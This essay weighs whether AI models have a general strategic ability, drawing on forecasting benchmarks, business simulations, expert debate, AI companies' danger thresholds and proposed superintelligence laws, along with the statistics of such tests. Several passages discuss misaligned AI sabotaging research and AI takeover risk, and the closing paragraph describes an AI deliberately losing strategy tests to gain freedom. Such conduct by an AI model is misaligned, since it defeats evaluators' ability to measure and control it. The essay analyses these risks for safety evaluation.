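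AI has done better on another benchmark, ForecastBench. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that models still trailed superforecasters there in October 2025, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that they were probably level by July 2026. However, some of the questions come with a market price, which a model can copy. Dominus found that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it, so a program that only repeated the price would have outscored most of them on those questions.

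Researchers also have to decide whether a forecasting score measures a trait of the AI model or of the whole system, including the software built around the model. This question doesn't arise for a human forecaster, who is still the same person with a better newsfeed. Metaculus' *FutureEval* ranks models that all receive the same fixed prompt, and separately lets developers build their own bots, adding software that searches for news, combines several forecasts or checks the reasoning. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covered 39 of these developers, concludes that this software makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model.

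### Running a company

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player runs a battery company for eight years. At first, an established type of battery provides about 80 percent of revenue and a new technology provides the rest. The player sets prices, predicts sales and divides a small research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery. Sales of the new one can grow very quickly by then, but only if the player has been investing in it for years.

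Allen and McDonald ran the simulation hundreds of times. They scored total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the final year, and weighted the three equally. They compared the results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students at a leading American university, who had studied the relevant theory and spent an hour or two on the exercise.

Up to early 2025, newer models generally did better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, and several others also beat the students' average. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models from later in 2025 scored below the students, because they protected the old business and neglected the new one. Among these later models, those that scored higher on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions tended to score lower in the simulation.

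A negative correlation like that would be serious evidence against a general ability, but it depended on the instructions. The standard prompt did not specify a goal, and GPT-5 made high profits, which many owners would consider a success. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new technology, scores again rose with release date. GPT-5 improved slightly, while o3-mini overspent on the technology and did much worse. The negative correlation may therefore reflect how models interpreted a vague goal as much as how well they could pursue one, just as governors' effects on taxes may reflect what the governors wanted.

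The simulation also allows a direct comparison of how closely results go together in people and in AI:

| Results compared | Correlation among students | Correlation among AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Profit and final revenue from new technology | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| Profit and total revenue | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Total revenue and final revenue from new technology | 0.56 | 0.76 |

All three correlations are higher for AI than for the students. This could reflect a wider range of ability rather than a stronger general factor, since the AI runs mix models as weak as GPT-3.5 with much better ones, while the students came from one selective school. The three results also come from the same run of the same company, so they can't show that skill carries over to another task.

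### Choosing between ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested a different part of business strategy. They asked AI models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects, all still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise more. Each model made 870 comparisons, judging every pair of projects twice, once in each order. For comparison, 346 managers also judged pairs of projects, and three investors with MBAs ranked all 30.

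The ranking by the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated 0.74 with the money raised, while the human evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The model ordered about 79 percent of pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60 percent for the best human. The 870 comparisons involve only 30 outcomes, so a 95 percent interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. Csaszar and colleagues found the advantage over people statistically significant, but the order of the leading models could easily change with another 30 projects.

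Gemini 2.5 Pro came first at choosing ventures but did worse than the average student at running a company. Results from one model on two tasks aren't enough to settle whether AI has a general strategic ability, especially when the goal of one task was vague. They do show that success in one test of business strategy doesn't guarantee success in another.

### Opponents and unfamiliar games

The battery company has no real rivals, and its competition consists only of news items and falling prices. Allen and McDonald recommend that future tests let models play against one another and against people, so that researchers can study escalation, deterrence and collusion.

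In 2022 Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 online games of the board game Diplomacy against 82 people, and it scored more than twice the human average. Cicero could negotiate alliances, but Meta had built it for this one game, with a planning program that steered what its language model wrote. Its success is therefore not evidence of a general trait that would also help it run a company.

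General-purpose models now do very well in some games they haven't practised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, and used moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. Learning new rules quickly would help in almost any strategic task. But these environments don't test how a model deals with opponents who lie or form coalitions.

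### The debate over whether AI can do strategy

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) presents both sides of the question in short essays in the journal *Strategy Science*. Felipe Csaszar argues that AI can do strategy, provided researchers make strategy "verifiable". A chess program can learn from millions of wins and losses, but strategy has no such clear signal of success. Csaszar proposes creating one with tests such as predicting how share prices will react to a company's announcements. He expects strategy to come from systems in which one AI agent proposes a plan, another criticizes it, and others simulate competitors and customers.

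Teppo Felin argues that AI cannot strategize, because it learns which patterns were common in the past, while strategy requires a theory about the future. He says a language model trained in 1633 on every scientific text then available would have rejected Galileo's view that the Earth moves around the Sun. He also cites a study in which venture capitalists who adopted data-driven tools invested more in companies that resembled past successes and less often in the unusual ones that became huge.

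The Galileo example sets a very high standard, since most scholars in 1633 would have failed it too. Karim Lakhani similarly argues that the fair comparison for AI systems is with real experts, who make many mistakes, not with a perfect reasoner. He adds that most innovation recombines existing ideas.

Another sceptic, McBride, argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026) that the design of language models favours common ideas and prevents them from making scientific or strategic breakthroughs. AI has since helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so the claim about science is wrong. The claim about strategy could still be right, because a bold strategy may take ten years to succeed or fail, whereas a mathematician can check a proof. Csaszar's argument would predict that difference.

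McBride and Csaszar both give reasons to expect uneven abilities. McBride calls strategic decision making "not a unified single skill" and expects models to do well wherever the answer depends on widely documented knowledge. If Csaszar is right, AI will improve fastest at the parts of strategy with quick, clear feedback, such as pricing, and more slowly at choosing which business to be in. According to the introduction to the journal's special issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, organizations will likewise probably start by handing over decisions where they can measure performance, even if those decisions need little deep reasoning.

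### Why abilities that go together in people may separate in AI

People usually need years of practice to learn a great deal about strategy, and along the way they also learn when the textbook is wrong. A written test of their knowledge can therefore roughly test their judgment. But a language model can absorb the textbooks without the practice. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win the battery simulation, four described it accurately from public teaching materials. The researchers had to disguise every name in the simulation to stop models from recalling the solution.

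Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who contributed to the *Strategy Science* debate, warns that language models do not transfer knowledge between related tasks as people expect. A model may define a concept correctly but fail to apply it to an example, which is rare in a person who understands the definition.

The special issue's introduction describes an experiment by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam that shows a similar split. They tested how well people and eight language models found useful analogies for business problems. People often overlooked good analogies but rarely chose bad ones, while the models found nearly all the good ones but also accepted many that didn't fit. The models would therefore rank above people on a test scored by how many good analogies they found, but below them if the test penalized accepting bad ones.

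Training can also separate abilities that develop together in people. If the mutualism model of intelligence is right, a child's abilities help one another grow. But developers can train an AI model intensively on programming, where a computer can check the answers, and do little to improve its negotiating. The model's strengths and weaknesses then depend on what the company wanted to sell and could measure. Some training probably improves all abilities, though, as the strong general factor across generations of models suggests.

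A test validated on people may not work for AI. Even if human managers who do well on an interview or a case study also tend to run companies well, researchers still have to show that the correlation holds for AI, and perhaps show it again for each new training method.

### Repeating a career from the same start

One advantage of studying AI models is that a researcher can give them the same simulated war a thousand times, whereas Lincoln directed only one civil war. In Allen and McDonald's simulation, the same decisions always produce the same results, so differences between runs come only from the model. For illustration, if one run had a reliability of 0.2, the average of 40 runs would have a reliability of 0.91 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

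Researchers can also save a simulated company in its fourth year, give copies to ten different models and compare the results. This would measure a leader effect without the inherited booms, dismissals and hiring that make human leaders hard to compare. It would also show what a rejected plan would have achieved.

Repetition removes luck within a scenario, but not the peculiarities of the scenario itself. A model might be good at selling batteries and nothing else. Suppose that general skill has a variance of 1, that a model's particular aptitude for each scenario also has a variance of 1, and that luck in a single run has a variance of 4. The reliability of the average as a measure of general skill is then:

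reliability = 1 / (1 + 1 / scenarios + 4 / total runs)

The reliability of the average score as a measure of general strategic ability is 0.49 with 100 runs of one scenario, and more runs of that scenario cannot raise it above 0.5. With ten runs of each of ten scenarios, it is 0.88. A hundred runs therefore measure general ability much better when they cover many kinds of contest, including some against live opponents.

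The small number of independent models is a harder limit. Only a few companies make leading models, and they train them on much of the same text, so 34 models are not 34 independent cases. If ten comparable models showed a correlation of 0.6 between negotiating and running a company, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, even if each score were perfectly reliable. Records of AI performance can be almost free of noise, while those of human leaders are very noisy. But studies of AI have far fewer independent cases to compare, and developers may replace the models before anyone finishes the study.

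## Defining AI danger thresholds by strategic ability

A danger threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer or government treats a system as posing a new degree of risk. Some writers would set one at the point where AI is better than people at strategy. AI companies and legislators need thresholds that someone can check, and they have mostly chosen narrower abilities.

### Proposals that put strategy first

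In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named "strategizing" as one of six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might acquire. It covers the planning, forecasting and prioritizing that help a system reach distant goals against intelligent opposition. Bostrom listed social manipulation separately, along with hacking, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve AI itself.

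Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) doesn't require a dangerous AI to be good at strategy. It defines "advanced capability" as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. The examples include scientific research and engineering as well as business, military and political strategy, so a system could qualify through science alone. The system must also make and carry out plans, and have "strategic awareness", meaning that it plans with a reasonably accurate picture of what it could achieve by gaining and keeping power. Almost any adult understands why power is useful, so strategic awareness doesn't require special skill at gaining power.

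The most direct proposal is *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025. It defines "strategically superhuman" agents as AI agents that can outdo even the most capable human groups when they act strategically in the real world. Strategic ability today typically includes at least:

- modelling and predicting the world, especially people and groups
- social skills, such as persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building
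- planning and acquiring resources over years, and adjusting the plans as situations change

The author claims that AI agents will not threaten humanity's existence before they reach human level at strategy, but probably will soon afterwards. An agent that was bad at solving Rubik's Cubes could pay or persuade people to solve them, so it could be dangerous without matching humans at everything. Conversely, AI that rapidly improved itself might still be poor at strategy if it had to learn about people from records rather than by dealing with them, although the author doesn't find this plausible.

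The proposal's author describes strategic skill as a broad range of skills that depend on the situation, and no more a single capability than intelligence is. Evidence against a general trait in people therefore doesn't refute the proposal, but it does make the threshold harder to apply. For example, it is unclear whether an AI that negotiates better than any diplomat but plans worse than an ordinary person has crossed it. The author admits that the concept is as vague as other AI milestones, but thinks it addresses the central problem more directly.

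One objection from readers was that people will use AI too, so the best human groups will keep getting better and AI agents might never overtake them. The author agreed this was possible but expected AI agents to be able to copy most of the ways people improve themselves, with exceptions such as brain implants. Another objection was that a clever agent on a laptop, with little money, would achieve little. The author replied that such an agent is not strategically superhuman, because the definition counts the resources it can use. The reader who raised this objection still doubted that superior strategy would quickly dominate all human efforts, but agreed that an AI with better strategy than people and $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage".

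### The case that better strategy brings little power

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, doubt that AI will gain much from long-term strategy. They accept that AI may far surpass people at processing information, but expect this advantage to shrink as plans get longer, because small uncertainties multiply over years and among many people. A powerful computer greatly improves a weather forecast for next week but hardly improves one for a day next year. Similarly, a plan that depends on dozens of moves and countermoves will fail if any predicted reaction is wrong.

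They also change who is competing. People can judge a software module or a bridge design on its own merits, so they can use AI for such work without giving it long-term goals. An AI pursuing a long-term plan would therefore face people with excellent AI tools for engineering, analysis and security. Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI staff, and expect the AI chief executive to have a small advantage at most. They doubt that boards would trust a strategy its author could not explain, like a chess program's queen sacrifice that makes sense only after calculating millions of variations.

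Training is another obstacle in their account. If an AI learns only from the final result, and each step carries some risk of a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. With a 1 percent risk at each step, an attempt at a 500-step task has a 0.7 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of avoiding every dead end. A company can't return to an earlier position and try another move, as a chess program can. The essay dates from 2022, when training by trial and error had worked mainly in games. Developers have since used it widely for mathematics and programming, so training is a weaker obstacle than it seemed, at least where computers can check the results.

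One reader of the essay replied that an AI needs only one superhuman strategy that works, so it isn't enough to show that most elaborate plans fail. Another questioned the division between short-term and long-term work. Scientists sometimes follow research programmes for decades. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a route to the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman later completed. By contrast, many executives care mainly about the next quarter, and many politicians about the next election.

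The forecasting evidence supports Barak and Edelman on prediction, since accuracy falls quickly with time and Tetlock's experts barely beat chance up to five years ahead. But a strategist doesn't have to foresee the distant future. A company can revise its plan every week, and small advantages accumulate. Someone with a 55 percent chance of winning each of 101 equally important contests has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of them. Barak and Edelman could answer that people with AI tools would have the same small advantages. Their conclusion therefore depends less on chaos than on whether people using AI they can trust can keep up with an AI acting for itself.

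### What human leaders can't tell us about AI

Barak and Edelman support their argument with the Swedish army's test scores. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1 percent.

This doesn't follow, because leaders can be only moderately bright even if intelligence matters a great deal, as the example of a job that depends on 16 qualities showed. Barak and Edelman doubt that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, because companies pay enough that they would already have hired such people. But a board that insists on exceptional intelligence has to accept less of something else, since few people are exceptional in several ways at once. An AI developer may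 not face that trade-off.

They make a stronger case that there is little evidence of a leadership talent as measurable and transferable as talent for chess. Their example is Steve Jobs, who was far more successful at Apple than at NeXT, the computer company he founded between his two periods at Apple. But the difficulty of ranking human strategists doesn't limit what a better strategist could achieve.

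Two board games show why. Competent adults are equally good at noughts and crosses, and a computer can't beat them because perfect play leads to a draw. The best chess players are also closely matched. In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400))

A grandmaster rated 30 points above another should score 54 percent against the other, while a chess program rated 800 points above both should score 99 percent against either. Someone who saw only the close results between top humans could not tell whether much better play was possible, as in chess, or impossible, as in noughts and crosses.

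Leaders are a similar case. Selection narrows the differences among them, so small leader effects don't rule out large gains beyond the human range.

Large leader effects would not prove that such gains exist either. Suppose a leader with skill *s* achieves a share 1 − (1/2)ˢ of what is possible. Leaders with skills of 1 and 3 achieve 50 percent and 87.5 percent, a gap of 37.5 points. A strategist with a skill of 10 achieves 99.9 percent, only 12.4 points more than the better leader. Government may work partly like this. Some autocrats have ruined their countries, so replacing a terrible ruler with a competent one can greatly improve growth, but that doesn't show how much a superhuman ruler would add.

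Experiments could address the question more directly by increasing an AI's ability and measuring how much its results improve. Barak and Edelman suggest one such experiment, which would compare simple and complex models trained with different amounts of unpredictability. Their argument would be supported if the more complex models lost their advantage as tasks became longer and less predictable. The experiments would also need opponents with AI tools, because the argument is about competition with people who have them.

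### What AI companies test for

AI companies haven't waited for this debate to end. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI can do | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people make and use them | People with basic technical training |
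| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the scarce expertise needed to develop them | A few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | None |
| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields | Large, top-tier research teams |

Other companies also set thresholds by domain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but no longer persuasion. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which already covered weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Persuasion and manipulation are part of strategic skill, but neither company set a threshold for strategy as a whole.

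Anthropic's tests of automated research cover only AI research for now, partly because it is easier to assess than fields such as energy or robotics. The company also argues that faster AI research alone could quickly bring about the other dangers. Bostrom similarly argued that an AI that could improve itself could use that ability to acquire the other superpowers, including strategizing.

Even this threshold is hard to apply. An AI crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year's improvements are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, making two years' progress in one is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

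Applying the numerical threshold still requires judgment. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR, an independent evaluator with access to private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that, according to a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Both statements can be true because the announcement concerned where the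 company's research is heading rather than a single model.

Later that month, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Companies therefore have to act on thresholds before anyone agrees exactly when an AI crossed them. A threshold for strategic ability would cause more disagreement, because researchers have a record of past AI progress to compare with but no such record of strategic ability.

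The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to the idea of a strategically dangerous agent, but it requires much less skill. Anthropic applies it to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for independent action and subterfuge. In the near term, the main concern is AI used inside AI companies, which could influence how developers train and test its successors. Such a system could do great harm even if it were a worse strategist than a good general or chief executive, because access can matter more than skill. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI can't pose an existential danger before it reaches human-level strategic skill.

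### Thresholds in proposed laws

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill has two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

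*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, words the broader definition to also include systems that only "match" human performance. Neither version, as described, specifies whether the comparison is with an average person, the best individual or the best team. The choice hardly matters now for arithmetic, but it matters for strategy, where an average adult is much less capable than a well-run government.

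The definition based on disempowerment is a strategic threshold, and it has the same difficulty as the laptop example. Whether an AI can disempower humanity depends on its access to money and machines and on how well people defend themselves, so better computer security could take a system below the threshold without changing the system itself. Regulators also can't test this ability directly and would have to infer it from lesser abilities.

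The bill's list of "precursor" traits seems intended for that purpose. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence and would ban any system with one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. Stan reports that a system's ability to change its own functions is another warning sign. These are mostly technical abilities that could help a system gain power, rather than skill in persuasion or long-term planning.

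Reason objects that the bill would ban AI for what it might do, and that its sponsors have said today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. The second point is a serious problem for anyone who wants to ban only future systems, though supporters of an immediate halt may consider it a merit. The example also shows the drawback of using precursors as thresholds, which is that they are easier to detect than the danger itself but appear in systems that may be far from causing it.

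The bill would separately pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new government department has set rules. Developers can count operations before they know what a model can do, but the count is a poor measure of the model's strategic ability. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

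An earlier Senate bill, introduced by the Republican Josh Hawley in 2025, would require a government programme to evaluate advanced AI. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that the programme would look for systems that can operate independently for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and perhaps modify themselves to escape human control. Most strategy requires long independent operation, but a system can run for months without having strategic skill.

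### One score or several

Anyone who still wants a strategic threshold has to decide whether to combine the component skills into one score. Suppose one AI scores 95 out of 100 for persuasion and 50 each for prediction and planning, while another scores 65 for all three. Both average 65, but the first may be able to talk an employee into giving it a password. Separate scores would show this difference. They would also fit the evidence better, since component skills were almost unrelated in some laboratory games and AI models' results vary with the task.

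Evaluators who use a profile of skills still need a rule for when to act. Suppose the profile covers three skills and the tests' errors are independent. If evaluators act when an AI reaches the limit on any one skill, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the overall chance of a false alarm is 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). If they act only when the AI reaches the limit on all three, and each test detects a dangerous level 90 percent of the time, they will recognize only 73 percent (0.9³) of systems that are dangerous on all three.

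Requiring all three skills could also miss a dangerous system that is weak in one of them. As the Rubik's Cube example suggests, an AI that plans poorly but persuades well could recruit people to plan for it. A high level in any one skill is therefore a better reason for closer examination, while the case for stopping development should depend on what the AI can do with the skills combined.

### Individuals or teams

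The strategically superhuman threshold compares AI with the best groups of humans, which is the right comparison for many dangers. An AI that tried to take over a country would face its police, army and companies, not one politician. Team members also pool knowledge and catch one another's mistakes, so an AI that beats the best individual may still lose to the best team. Copies of an AI may also work as a team, so an evaluator should state how many copies can take part and how much computing power they can use.

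Nobody knows which human groups are best at strategy, because most governments and armies have too few comparable results. A practical test would have to compare the AI with a specific group, such as five experienced negotiators with a week to prepare. If the AI beat that team, the result would be clear, but it wouldn't be enough evidence to call the AI's strategy superhuman.

The human baseline also rises as people get better tools. Anthropic addresses a similar problem in its threshold for new weapons by comparing AI with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline shows how far AI has progressed, but defenders will have current tools, so their chances depend on how AI compares with people who have those tools. A strategic test should include both comparisons. If AI easily beats unaided teams but only draws with teams that have AI assistants, that would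 support Barak and Edelman's argument.

### Skill alone or skill plus resources

To compare skill, an evaluator must give both sides equal money, information and time, but estimating danger also depends on what the AI will control after release. The definition of "strategically superhuman" combines skill and resources, so an AI could cross the threshold because someone gave it more money, even if its skill hadn't changed.

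Keeping skill and resources separate is more useful. A developer can test skill before release, and a company or government can then limit what a highly skilled system may control. For example, an AI that has beaten expert teams might advise on investments but need a person's approval to move money. The limits would have to depend on both skill and resources, because a less skilled system can also be dangerous with enough access. Skill can also bring in resources. An agent that starts with $1,000 and is good at persuasion may end up with much more, so the test should include some long contests in which players can acquire resources.

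### How many contests a test needs

Suppose that evaluators let an AI compete against expert human teams with equal resources, and want to know whether it wins more than half the time. The number of contests they need is approximately:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Here *p* is the AI's true win rate. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For a true win rate of 60 percent, the result is about 194.

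| True win rate | Independent contests needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

If each contest occupied five people for a week, 194 contests would take 970 person-weeks, or about 19 years of work for one person. This would be expensive but possible for a large company or government. Contests that lasted a year each would be impractical unless many teams played at the same time.

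An AI that won about half its contests could still be better than the teams. If it won 97 of 194, the 95 percent confidence interval for its win rate would run from about 43 to 57 percent. The overall rate could also hide a dangerous strength, which matters if an AI needs only one strategy that works. For example, an AI would win about half the contests overall if it always won one kind, which made up 5 percent of the test, and won 47 percent of the rest.

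The contests must also be independent, which repeated runs of one scenario are not. If evaluators run each scenario *m* times and results within a scenario have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of contests is:

effective number = total contests / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If evaluators run each of 20 scenarios ten times, and runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 contests provide as much information as 54 independent ones. To match 194 independent contests, they would need about 72 scenarios, or 720 contests.

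### Reliable scores on unrealistic tests

Running a simulation more times makes an AI's score more reliable, but it doesn't make the simulation more like the real world. Suppose skill in the simulation correlates 0.4 with real-world strategic skill, and a single run has a reliability of 0.2. The score from one run will correlate only 0.18 (0.4 × √0.2) with real-world skill. After 1,000 runs the reliability is almost 1, so the score measures skill in the simulation very precisely, but its correlation with real-world skill still can't rise above 0.4.

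To raise that ceiling, evaluators would have to change the contests so that players can invent moves, hide information, form alliances and break promises. Some contests would also have to last long enough for opponents to learn from one another. Evaluators could then check the scores against results from limited real tasks, such as running a small business, where a mistake would do little harm. The tasks that would test the scores best, such as directing a war, are too dangerous to use.

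An AI that recognizes a strategy test may also have a reason to lose, if losing means that its developer will give it more freedom, a problem that calculation tests don't have. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Repeating the test doesn't help, because an AI can lose on purpose every time, which would produce a low but highly reliable score. Evaluators can therefore trust a low score less when the AI is better at strategy.
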